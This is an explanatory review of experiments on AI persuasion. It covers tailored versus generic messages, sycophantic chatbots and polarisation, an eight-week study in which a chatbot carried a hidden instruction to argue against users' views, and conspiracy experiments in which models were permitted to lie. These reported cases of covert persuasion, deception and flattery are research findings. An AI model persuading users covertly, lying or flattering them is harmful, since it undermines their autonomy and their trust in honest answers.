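The table gives the increase in support compared with the control group, in percentage points. Generic messages did slightly better than tailored ones on average, though chance could explain the difference (P = 0.226). Giving GPT-4 more attributes didn't clearly help either. Each extra one changed the effect by 0.13 points on average (P = 0.20). None of the messages worked on renewable energy, possibly because support was already very high.

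The generic NATO message was more effective than either the message tailored to the reader or the one tailored to somebody else. But the message tailored to the reader was almost six times as effective as the mismatched one, so a researcher who had left out the generic group would have reported a large benefit from tailoring.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three explanations. The best arguments for these positions may appeal to most people. GPT-4 may have misrepresented what people in a particular group believe. Or it may have represented the group's typical view accurately but written to every member as if they held it, which would make its messages stereotyped and off-putting.

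Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear gain from tailoring. They ran two experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. GPT-4 gave people a generic message, a message tailored to their demographics and politics, or one of two kinds of conversation. In the conversations, it either argued its case directly or used motivational interviewing, a technique that prompts people to find their own reasons to change.

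Every message argued against the participant's initial view, and the researchers counted movement toward the message's side as positive. By this measure, attitudes moved about 2.5 to 4 points, except that motivational interviewing had no significant effect on immigration attitudes. The tailored message was not clearly better than the generic one. The researchers could reliably detect differences as small as about 1.5 to 2 points, so they could have missed a smaller benefit from tailoring.

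By contrast, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) originally suggested that tailoring made GPT-4 more persuasive in live debates. In the study, 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes, with sides assigned at random. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The study measured participants' agreement with the opponent's side afterwards on a 5-point scale. When GPT-4 had the personal information, the odds of greater agreement were 81% higher than in debates between two people without it. When GPT-4 didn't have the information, the odds were 22% higher, which was not statistically significant.

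Both figures are comparisons with human opponents, so they don't establish that the personal information made the difference. That requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the information. The original article reported a significant difference (P = 0.04), but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) replaced this result because of a calculation error. In the corrected result, the odds were 48.7% higher with the personal information, but the 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher (P = 0.07). The debates are therefore compatible with both no gain from tailoring and a large one.

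### The dispute over null results

Teeny and Matz, who had found gains from personalised persuasion in their own research, responded to Hackenburg and Margetts's finding in a published letter. They warned against treating it as conclusive evidence that generative AI can't make personalised messages more persuasive. They thought the experiment might have missed a gain because GPT-4 may not have personalised the messages enough, and because it had only simple demographic facts to work with instead of rich psychological ones.

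In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) accepted the warning and said they had never concluded that personalisation doesn't work. They also agreed that their messages may have been too weakly personalised. In their original data, people who read a tailored message were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of a generic one to say it would appeal most to someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. But they rejected the objection about demographics, arguing that party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns have this information but rarely have personality scores.

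That reply is stronger for campaigns than for chatbots. A campaign usually works from a voter database, but an assistant with access to months of conversation may have much more information about someone's personality and worries. A null result for ten demographic attributes is therefore weak evidence about what such an assistant could do.

In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, tailored messages were 1.37 points less persuasive than generic ones. The P value of 0.226 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 3.6 points less persuasive to 0.8 points more. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against a gain of 2 or 3 points from this kind of tailoring, but it can't rule out a gain of half a point.

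Some studies of psychological tailoring measure how persuasive a message seems rather than whether it changes anyone's mind. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven sub-studies with 1,788 people in total. Messages that ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than non-personalised ones. The outcomes included how effective people found a message and how much they were willing to pay or donate.

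In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) matched political advertisements to openness, a personality trait that reflects an interest in new experiences. They measured persuasion only through ratings. In each of four British studies, between 440 and about 800 people rated how persuasive they found ten advertisements, from 1 to 5. Two studies used real Facebook advertisements, and the other two used advertisements that GPT-3 or ChatGPT had rewritten to appeal to people with high or low openness.

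People rated advertisements lower when the ads didn't match their personality, but the differences were small. For each standard deviation of mismatch, ratings fell by 0.07 to 0.08 points for the real advertisements and 0.03 points for ChatGPT's versions. For GPT-3's versions, the drop was 0.01 points and not statistically significant.

Simchon and colleagues estimate that removing a typical mismatch would persuade another 2,490 people out of every 100,000. They count people as persuaded when their rating of the advertisement passes the midpoint of the scale, whether or not they have changed their view of the policy. They defend this measure by citing a meta-analysis in which perceived persuasiveness correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions, but a correlation of that size leaves more than 80% of the variation unexplained. The studies of AI-written advertisements also didn't test a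 generic version, so they can't show whether a matched advertisement is more persuasive than a good one written for everyone.

Stafford notes in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that the differences between individual advertisements in these data are much larger than the effect of matching. A campaign could therefore gain more by finding a better advertisement than by matching the ones it has. The matching effect does seem repeatable, though. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found in three further studies that personality-matched political advertisements kept their advantage even when a pop-up warned people about the targeting.

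### A small gain in the largest experiment

Measuring a gain of less than a point takes a much larger sample. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The models tried to move people toward a position set in advance by the researchers, who measured agreement with it on a 100-point scale.

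The researchers tried three ways of personalising the conversations. They gave some models the person's initial rating and a written explanation of it. They trained others on past conversations that included this information and nine demographic and political details. They used the same data to train a separate model to predict which of several replies would most persuade a particular person, and the chatbot sent that reply.

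Personalisation added 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The gain is statistically clear but small compared with those from other changes. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points over simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Two versions of GPT-4o, released about seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points.

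This result partly answers Teeny and Matz. A person's own explanation of an opinion is far more specific than age or religion, and a model trained on the results of earlier conversations relies less on guesswork about what works. But none of the three methods used a psychological profile.

The comparison also leaves out tailoring during the conversation. A chatbot without a profile can still respond to what someone says, and these conversations lasted seven turns on average. The 0.43 points is therefore the gain from having information in advance, beyond whatever the chatbot could learn during the conversation.

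Conversations were 41% more persuasive than a written message with GPT-4o, and 52% more with GPT-4.5. Adapting to each reply could explain part of this advantage, but a conversation also lets a model present more facts, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that using more facts was associated with greater persuasion. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for conversation, so how much it adds is still uncertain.

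### Tests outside political surveys

People in a survey experiment read messages that they might ignore elsewhere. *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (El Fraihi, Amieur et al., 2026) tested personalised messages in real advertising campaigns on Meta's platforms. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 wrote advertisements for four demographic groups, changing the tone, adding themes relevant to the group or emphasising different parts of the source material.

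Personalised advertisements didn't get significantly more engagement than non-personalised ones, and some strategies reduced engagement in some groups. How people rated the advertisements' appeal in surveys sometimes didn't match how they behaved, which is another reason to be cautious about perceived persuasiveness. Engagement doesn't measure a change of opinion either.

Personalised text changed who saw the advertisements, shifting delivery toward the intended group by up to 8%, even though the researchers had not told Meta whom to target. Meta's predictions about who would find an advertisement relevant limited the shift. Wording can influence which people hear an argument without making the argument more convincing. For a sponsor promoting opposite messages, this effect on delivery could matter more than a small gain in persuasiveness.

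Personalised assistants may become more influential as people get used to them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, followed 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot kept no information between sessions, another received summaries of earlier conversations, and a third received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the person's life and personality.

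Participants rated both personalised versions as more personalised than the basic one, by 0.67 and 0.79 SD. Teeny and Matz suspected that the personalisation in GPT-4's messages was too weak to notice, but that is unlikely here. Yet after the first session, people using the personalised versions were less inclined to follow the advice, by 0.35 SD with memory and 0.41 SD with the questionnaire. The version with memory had no stored memories yet, so its instructions to personalise may have caused the drop. All three groups became more willing to follow advice over the five days, and the questionnaire group's willingness rose faster than that of the group without personalisation.

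Personalisation also made no significant difference to how close people felt to the chatbot, or to how many impossible suggestions they accepted from it in a final task. One exploratory analysis found that people disclosed more personal details as the days went on, and that disclosure rose faster when the chatbot had a memory. Those details would give such an assistant more information for tailoring later answers. The study is evidence about trust and reliance, but only indirectly about political persuasion, because it didn't measure opinions on any issue and the chatbot wasn't trying to move people toward a particular side.

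### Choosing the side instead of the wording

The persuasion experiments measure how much tailoring helps persuade people toward a side the researchers chose. A small gain therefore doesn't show how far a chatbot could push people apart by arguing different sides to different people, which it could do with generic arguments.

Hackenburg and Margetts's generic messages raised support by 6.2 points on average. Suppose a chatbot gave each of two equal-sized camps a generic case for the side that camp already favoured, and arguments for both sides worked equally well. One camp would move up 6.2 points and the other down 6.2, so the gap between them would widen by 12.4 points while the average stayed the same. If personalised wording added the 0.43 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, the gap would widen by less than 1 more point. The real change might be smaller, because people have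 less room to move toward a view they already hold. Only experiments that choose the chatbot's side separately for each user can measure this change.

In Argyle and colleagues' experiments, even the messages they called generic argued against each participant's initial view, so GPT-4 gave people with opposing views opposite arguments. On average, these messages moved participants toward the middle about as much as the messages GPT-4 wrote when it also had their profiles.

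## Do conversations with AI move people in opposite directions?

Conversations with AI have moved people in opposite directions in several experiments. The largest shifts came from chatbots that researchers had told which side to argue. Ordinary assistants have had smaller effects, and in a broad test of everyday decisions they brought people with opposing leanings closer together.

### Advice that narrowed the gap

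In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, an ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between opposing groups. The experiment also tested whether more sycophancy would widen it. The 30 tasks came from an earlier study, so the researchers couldn't pick tasks to favor a particular result. The tasks included estimating a tax bill, rating a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation, and deciding how much of $3, if any, to send to a stranger.

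Participants first read the task and said which way they were leaning, for example toward sending the stranger a substantial amount or toward sending little or nothing. The researchers then randomly assigned one of three conditions, and each participant went through all three on different tasks. In the control condition, participants decided without a chat. In the second, they first talked for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot instructed to imitate products such as ChatGPT. In the third, the chatbot was also told to help them feel confident in their leaning. The chats opened with a prepared message that stated the participant's leaning, so the chatbot didn't have to infer it.

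The table compares people who talked to a chatbot with people who leaned the same way but didn't talk to one. Leaning up means leaning toward the higher choice, such as sending more money. Effects are in standard deviations of the choices people made without a chat.

| Chatbot | Share of its arguments that supported the user's leaning | Effect on people leaning up | Effect on people leaning down | Change in the gap |
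|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62% | −0.113 | +0.103 | −0.216 |
| More sycophantic | 77% | −0.012 | +0.021 | −0.033 |

The ordinary chatbot favoured users' leanings, but both groups moved away from those leanings. The drift back toward the middle that often happens when people answer a second question can't explain this result, because people in the control condition also stated a leaning and had the same chance to drift.

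These opposite shifts almost cancel out. In most tasks, about half the participants leaned each way. If the two groups were exactly the same size, the average effect of the ordinary chatbot would be about −0.005 SD. Researchers who hadn't recorded which way participants leaned would probably have concluded that the advice made no difference.

With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was almost the same as without a chat, and the slight narrowing could be due to chance (P = 0.34). The extra sycophancy therefore pushed people apart only enough to undo the narrowing seen with the ordinary chatbot.

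Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. When asked to assume that the chatbot was sycophantic, 82.3% predicted that it would widen the gap. Only 10.0% predicted that the gap would narrow as much as it did. The survey had asked about sycophancy just beforehand, which may have encouraged some of the researchers to predict a wider gap.

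### Why sycophantic advice can bring people together

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people learn something from the chatbot and discount its flattery. In the earlier example, two people guess 35 and 65 when the true value is 50. A sycophantic adviser shifts its answer 5 points toward each person's guess, telling the first 45 and the second 55. If both people expect this, they correct for it and arrive at 50.

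If the adviser unexpectedly shades its answer by 10 points, the users hear 40 and 60. They still correct by 5, so they end up at 45 and 55. The gap narrows from 30 points to 10, whereas with the usual shading it would have closed completely. Users who don't realise that the adviser flatters them also converge less, because they accept the usual shaded answers of 45 and 55 without correcting them.

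Several results fit this account. The gap narrowed more in conversations where the chatbot raised a larger share of opposing arguments or stated more objective facts. It also narrowed more among people who used AI at least weekly (P = 0.02), who may be more used to its flattery. Longer conversations didn't narrow the gap more, which makes it less likely that the narrowing came just from extra time to think. But the researchers didn't randomise what the chatbot said in each conversation, so these patterns are only suggestive.

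Another possibility is that the chat made people's choices more random. When most people in a group have chosen the same end of a scale, random changes can only move those people toward the other end, so opposing groups appear to converge. Conlon and Schwardmann found some sign of this in the three tasks with two options. When they replaced the choices in those tasks with participants' certainty about which option was better, the gap narrowed by 0.134 SD instead of about 0.21. Randomness doesn't explain the remaining effect well, because the chat also made people more accurate on questions with a correct answer.

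The ordinary chatbot in the experiment doesn't seem to have been less sycophantic than most. The researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, and about three-quarters were less sycophantic than it was. All 102 gave more supporting than opposing arguments on average.

It is less clear whether the result extends to politics. Few of the tasks involved a political opinion, and none was about a party or candidate. Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy might have stronger effects on questions tied to people's identity. Participants also had only one short conversation about each decision, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when someone returns to the same subject for months.

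### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four models. Conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with disagreeable chatbots made them less extreme and less certain.

This conflicts with Conlon and Schwardmann's result less than it seems to. The chatbots that changed attitudes were explicitly sycophantic or disagreeable, and Conlon and Schwardmann note that standard models in the same study had no effect. Both studies suggest that adding sycophancy pushes people toward more extreme views, and neither found that an ordinary assistant pushed them apart.

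The studies differ on whether people want more sycophancy. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, Rathje and colleagues warn that people's preference for sycophantic AI could create "echo chambers". Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The findings may differ because of what the sycophantic chatbot was compared with. People may prefer a flattering chatbot to one that challenges them, but see no benefit in more flattery than an ordinary assistant already gives.

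Attitude extremity usually means distance from the middle of the scale. If the midpoint is 50 and one person moves from 70 to 75 while another moves from 30 to 25, extremity rises by 5 points for both, so the opposite movements don't cancel out. But someone who moves from 45 to 55 has changed sides without becoming any more or less extreme. Extremity is therefore a poor measure of how many people changed their minds, although it measures movement away from the middle well.

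In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) asked 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to choose an issue they cared about and write down their position. Participants then exchanged up to four rounds of messages with a chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. Their positions became no more or less extreme in the other versions than when the chatbot posed as a member of their own party and agreed with them.

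The conversations did change how people felt about the parties. When the chatbot posed as a member of the other party who agreed with the participant, it reduced the gap between how warmly participants felt toward their own party and toward the other by about 11% of its starting level. This effect had faded when the researchers asked again at least a month later. Since everyone talked to some version of the chatbot, the experiment doesn't show how any version compares with no conversation. It also doesn't show whether people would have moved more on an issue they cared about less.

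### An average of zero in unsteered political chats

A larger test of ordinary political chats found no average effect, but it wasn't designed to detect movement in opposite directions. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) first measured the political leanings of 43 models by having them answer survey questions and vote on bills and court cases. For each of four topics, the researchers then chose models that leaned relatively far left or right.

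In the experiment, 1,523 Americans considered one proposal each on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. They said whether they supported or opposed each proposal, either after a three-minute chat with an AI model or without a chat. Some models were told to argue a particular side, while others were told only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

The unsteered models did not detectably move people toward the model's side. The estimated effect was −0.2 percentage points, with an odds ratio of 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.17), where 1 means no effect. The interval rules out an odds ratio of about 1.56, the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful. Telling a model to argue a side increased movement toward that side by 10.6 percentage points compared with the unsteered chats.

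This outcome is a signed effect, but it measures movement toward or away from the model's leaning rather than the user's earlier opinion. If a right-leaning model agreed with its users, and conservatives moved right while liberals moved left, the conservatives would count as moving toward the model's side and the liberals as moving away from it. The two shifts could then cancel out in the average.

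The zero may reflect the lack of a consistent push rather than opposite effects that cancel out. The unsteered conversations ended on the side the model was expected to favour only 50% of the time, compared with 60% when it was instructed to argue that side, so the models' leanings on survey questions may have had little influence on what they argued in the chat.

The second detail points the other way, because people moved less toward the model's side when that side opposed their own party. In the unsteered chats, the odds ratio for this difference was 0.55. A difference that large around an average of zero would mean that some people moved toward the model's side while others moved away. But the difference was no longer statistically significant in these chats after correction for multiple tests (adjusted P = 0.082). It also contradicted the researchers' prediction and their pilot results,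 and they say it needs to be replicated. Their planned group comparisons didn't include people's earlier views of the proposals, which would have been a more direct check.

### What people post online

Changes in what people write don't necessarily reflect changes in what they believe. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, studied millions of comments posted on Reddit's largest political forum before and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They scored each comment's political slant by comparing its wording with speeches in the US Congress.

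After the release, liberal-leaning authors' comments became more liberal, and conservative-leaning authors' comments became more conservative. The average shift would move the median author on either side into the most extreme 30% of that side. Comments also became less hostile and less toxic.

The outward shift appeared mainly among less active users, whose comments also showed more signs of AI assistance, such as greater length and more predictable wording. Comments with these signs tended to echo the post above them. This made replies to like-minded posts more partisan and replies to opponents more moderate. The increase in partisanship was stronger, so the forum as a whole became more divided.

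These results describe the text people published. Someone who asks ChatGPT to write a reply may post a more partisan comment than they would have written themselves, even if their opinion hasn't changed. The comment might change its readers' opinions, but the slant of the comments doesn't measure that.

The study also relies on a comparison over time, without random assignment. Wang and colleagues ran several checks that suggest the 2022 midterm elections and wider trends on Reddit don't explain the change. They couldn't tell for certain which comments were written with AI. AI-assisted comments may also use more of the formal political vocabulary found in speeches, which could make them look more partisan without any change in the position they take.

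### Arguing against every user for eight weeks

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment on persuasion in everyday chatbot use, with 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. The participants used a custom-built chatbot for their own purposes, and the researchers paid them to have at least ten conversations a week.

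The issue was universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly divided participants into three groups:

- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.
- For 1,106 people, the chatbot had no such instruction.
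- Another 632 people used the same unmodified chatbot for eight weeks, then had one overtly persuasive conversation against their view during the final survey.

The chatbot argued against basic income with supporters and for it with opponents, which would pull both groups inward if it persuaded them. With people who had no view either way, it argued a randomly chosen side. The researchers counted movement toward the chatbot's side as positive.

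The covert instruction moved people by 0.034 standard deviations (SD) on a three-question measure of support (95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.069). The single overt conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. On a question about payments of $1,500 a month, the covert instruction made a difference of 1 percentage point, and the overt conversation made a difference of 21 points.

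The covert chatbot had few openings to argue its assigned side and raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the covert group had seen the topic mentioned. The researchers then tried to create more openings by adding an economics news story and conversation suggestions to everyone's chatbot. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen at least one mention, but only 44% had a conversation in which the chatbot clearly argued its side. Its sentences about basic income typically totaled 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat.

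The rarity of arguments explains only part of why this effect was smaller than the overt effect. When Velez and colleagues adjusted for the share of people who received an argument, the estimated effect rose to 0.068 SD, still less than a fifth of the overt effect. They also used people's earlier conversations to predict how many chances to persuade each person would give the chatbot. The third with the most predicted chances had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but didn't move any further.

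The effect may also have faded before the final survey. It was 0.099 SD among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the previous 24 hours, but this group wasn't random, so the comparison is only suggestive. By contrast, the researchers measured the overt effect immediately after the conversation.

An earlier test on the same platform found a larger effect when people had a reason to discuss the subject. The researchers paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media and randomly chose whether it gave a positive view or a balanced one. The positive version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD. Three weeks later the effect was 0.10 SD, and after nine weeks it was 0.03 SD and no longer statistically significant.

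Even when the persuasion was covert, users were 0.13 SD more inclined to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and 0.12 SD more inclined to call it biased, than people who used the unmodified chatbot. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they trusted it as much and sent about as many messages. Users recognised overt persuasion much more easily, with differences of 1.55 SD for trying to persuade and 1.28 SD for bias.

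The experiment may understate what a determined company could do, because the chatbot was limited to one or two sentences on basic income per conversation and participants knew that they might encounter persuasive information. Persuasion was also made easier in some ways, because few people have firm views on basic income and the researchers created extra openings for the chatbot. The experiment had no group in which the chatbot argued for each person's existing view, so it doesn't show how far the same approach could push people apart.

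### What the unsigned average would have shown

Velez and colleagues' results also show how much researchers can miss by comparing only average support for basic income. Velez and colleagues don't report that average, but the effects they give for each group allow a rough estimate. In the covert group, 855 people initially supported basic income (60%), 468 opposed it (33%) and 99 were neutral (7%). The other two groups had almost the same shares.

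The calculation multiplies each group's effect by its share of participants, counting movement toward basic income as positive and movement away from it as negative:

covert: 0.33 × 0.057 − 0.60 × 0.022 ≈ +0.006 SD

overt: 0.33 × 0.22 − 0.60 × 0.42 ≈ −0.18 SD

Neutral people drop out because about half of them heard each side, assuming both sides were equally persuasive to them.

| Persuasion | Effect on initial opponents | Effect on initial supporters | Signed average, as reported | Unsigned average, as calculated here |
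|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert, eight weeks | +0.057 | −0.022 | 0.034 | +0.006 |
| One overt conversation | +0.22 | −0.42 | 0.36 | −0.18 |

The covert effect almost disappears. There were nearly twice as many supporters as opponents, but supporters moved less than half as far, so the two groups' total movements were about the same size. The signed estimate already had a standard error of 0.018 SD, so a study of this size could not reliably distinguish an unsigned effect of 0.006 from zero.

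The overt effect does not fully cancel out because supporters outnumbered opponents and moved almost twice as far. The unsigned average is half the size of the signed one. If the two groups had been equally large, the unsigned average would have been about −0.10 SD. A researcher who saw only the drop in average support might conclude that the chatbot had argued against basic income with everyone, when it had also persuaded many opponents to view the policy more favourably.

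The covert chatbot reduced the divergence between supporters and opponents by about 0.08 SD, and the overt conversation reduced it by about 0.64 SD. Both figures are rough because Velez and colleagues chose to compare supporters and opponents after seeing the data. The covert figure is especially uncertain because the difference between the chatbot's effects on the two groups could easily be due to chance.

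### Raising and lowering the same belief

Experiments on conspiracy theories show that the same model can strengthen or weaken people's belief in them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to talk with a model that argued either for or against the theory. Most of the theories were false. The models had permission to lie, except in the experiment where the researchers instructed them to be accurate.

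| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with an instruction to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

If the two groups in the first row were the same size, the average change across everyone would be less than 1 point. Everyone in the experiment had a persuasive conversation, so these are changes over time. Costello and colleagues justify the lack of a control group by citing earlier experiments with the same set-up, in which people who talked to the AI about an unrelated topic hardly changed their beliefs.

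In the basic income experiment, by contrast, the chatbot's side depended on what each person already thought, so the gap between supporters and opponents narrowed. Here, everyone started out unsure and the chatbot's side was random, as in the birth-date example, so splitting people by prior belief or party wouldn't reveal the opposite movements.

Party, conservatism, religion, race and age also didn't reliably predict how far people moved, but attitudes to AI did. People who trusted AI more moved further in either direction, while frequent users of AI moved less. Hearing the case for a theory rather than the case against it made a difference of about 39 points among the quarter of participants who were easiest to move, and 17.5 points among the quarter who were hardest to move.

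The average changes in the first experiment were similar, but individual changes were distributed differently. When the model argued against a theory, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory. Small increases in belief were more common when the model promoted a theory.

Participants rated the misleading model, which promoted the theory, about as biased as the other version, but more informative and more collaborative. In the basic income experiment, by contrast, people noticed even brief attempts at persuasion. One likely reason for the difference is that Costello and colleagues' participants had named a theory they found partly believable, so a model that supported it seemed to agree with them.

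A model can also move people in the opposite direction from its instructions. When instructed to promote the theory, GPT-5.2 tried to do so in only 21% of conversations and argued against it in most of the others. Belief fell by an average of 14 points. GPT-4o behaved similarly, but less often, when also instructed to be accurate. It didn't promote the theory in 15% of conversations, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points among those participants. Grouping people only by the model's instructions would therefore combine some opposite effects.

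After the first experiment, another conversation corrected the model's false claims, and belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. The correction came immediately, so this result doesn't show how easily people would change a belief they had held for weeks.

What people said they would post changed differently from what they believed. In the last experiment, participants wrote a social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. After the models argued against a theory, the share of people willing to post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 promoted a theory, belief rose by more than 20 points on the 100-point scale. The share willing to post in support of it rose by less than 9 percentage points with either model, which could be due to chance. A study of public posts alone would have missed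 much of this increase in belief.

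## What can an experiment prove when the average effect is zero?

An experiment can sometimes prove that a chatbot moved people in opposite directions even when the average effect is zero. It usually can't identify who moved, and it gives only a range for how many did. Random assignment shows the spread of opinions with and without the chatbot, but not what a person who used the chatbot would have thought without it.

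If the two groups have the same mean but different spreads, the chatbot must have changed some people's answers. If those changes add up to zero, some people must have moved up and others down, so evidence that the effects were unequal is also evidence that they went in opposite directions. This reasoning only holds if the true average effect is zero, but every estimate has a margin of error. If the true average is 1 point, half of the people could have moved up 2 points and the rest not at all.

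### How much individual effects vary

Suppose opinions have an SD of σ_t among people who used the chatbot and σ_c among people who didn't. Then

variance of individual effects = σ_t² + σ_c² − 2ρσ_tσ_c

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes that each person could have had. An experiment that observes one outcome per person can't measure ρ, but a correlation always lies between −1 and 1. When ρ is 1, the right-hand side equals (σ_t − σ_c)². When ρ is −1, it equals (σ_t + σ_c)². Taking square roots gives

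|σ_t − σ_c| ≤ SD of individual effects ≤ σ_t + σ_c

In the example of 1,000 users, everyone moves 5 points up or down and the average effect is zero, so the true SD of individual effects is 5. Without the chatbot, the SD of ratings is 21.2. A researcher who knew only the SDs of the ratings could narrow the SD of individual effects to the ranges in the third column.

| Influence | SD of ratings with the chatbot | Possible SD of individual effects | Possible SD when prior camp is known |
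|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points outward | 25.0 | 3.8 to 46.2 | 5.0 to 30.4 |
| 5 points inward | 18.0 | 3.2 to 39.2 | 5.0 to 30.4 |
| 5 points up or down by birth date | 21.8 | 0.6 to 43.0 | 0.8 to 30.8 |

The lower bounds for the outward push and the inward pull are fairly close to the truth, but the lower bound for birth dates is almost zero. The bound is exactly zero when seven in twelve users move inward and the rest move outward, which leaves the SD of ratings unchanged.

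Galanter, Carone and colleagues (2022), in *Can the potential benefit of individualizing treatment be assessed using trial summary statistics alone?*, discuss these bounds for medical trials and credit them to Volkmann. Several research teams had argued that if a depression trial's two groups have similar SDs, there is little evidence that choosing treatments individually would help. Galanter and colleagues reject this argument because, when the two SDs are equal, the SD of individual effects could be anything from zero to twice the SD of the outcomes.

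The upper bounds are hard to believe for a short conversation. They could be reached only if the people who would have been the strongest supporters without the chatbot became the strongest opponents with it. If a researcher assumes that the correlation between each person's two outcomes is at least 0.9, the upper bound for the outward push falls from 46.2 to 11.0. The true correlation in this example is 0.99, but a researcher couldn't confirm that from the experiment, so the bound of 11.0 depends on the researcher's judgement.

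Recording people's prior opinions narrows the range without such an assumption. The total variance of individual effects is the variance between groups' average effects plus the average variance within groups. With the outward push, the average effect is −5 in the lower camp and +5 in the upper one. The variance between camps is therefore 25, which raises the lower bound to the true SD of 5. Prior opinion helps little in the birth-date case, because the average effect is zero in both camps. Galanter and colleagues also derive tighter bounds for scales with fixed ends, but these help mainly when answers are spread widely across the scale. They don't narrow any of the ranges in the example.

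### How many people changed sides

For a yes-or-no question, the harder number to pin down is how many people the chatbot turned against a position. Let p_c be the share who say yes without the chatbot and p_t the share who say yes with it. Everyone whom the chatbot turned against the position would have said yes without it and says no with it. Their share can't be larger than p_c, the share who would have said yes, or 1 − p_t, the share who now say no. If support fell, their share must also be at least as large as the fall:

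max(0, p_c − p_t) ≤ share turned against ≤ min(p_c, 1 − p_t)

If support is 50% in both groups, the range runs from 0 to 50%.

Kallus proves that no narrower range is possible without more information, and that splitting people by characteristics recorded beforehand can narrow it. The researcher works out the bounds for each kind of person and averages them. Suppose half the participants supported the position at the start and half opposed it:

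| Prior view | Say yes without the chatbot | Say yes with the chatbot | Share turned against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 90% | 80% | 10% to 20% |
| Opponents | 10% | 20% | 0% to 10% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 5% to 15% |

Overall support is still 50% in both groups, but the chatbot must now have turned at least 5% of people against the position. Since overall support didn't change, it must have turned an equal share in favour. Between 10% and 30% of people therefore gave a different answer because of the chatbot.

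The range rarely shrinks to a single number. Kallus shows that this happens only if, for almost every kind of person, the answer is certain in at least one of the two groups. For example, if every prior supporter would have said yes without the chatbot, a fall to 80% would mean that the chatbot turned exactly 20% of them. But people with a recorded opinion still change their minds or answer inconsistently, so some uncertainty usually remains.

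The same bounds apply to the persuasion rate, which counts only people who would otherwise have said no. In the example, the rate could be from 0 to 100% if the researcher knows only the totals, and from 10% to 30% if the researcher also knows people's prior views. Kaji and Cao (2025), in *Assessing Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects*, extend this idea from yes-or-no answers to scales and also bound the average effect on people who would have had low outcomes without the treatment.

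Their method can prove that opposite effects occurred even if nobody recorded prior opinions. Suppose ratings in each camp of the 1,000-user example follow a bell curve. The lowest half of ratings averages 32.5 without the chatbot and 35.5 with its inward pull. The chatbot must therefore have raised the ratings of people who would otherwise have been in the lowest half by at least 3 points on average. The rise is exactly 3 points if the same people are still the lowest half after using the chatbot, and larger if they aren't. Since the overall average didn't change, the chatbot must have lowered the other half's ratings by at least 3 points on average.

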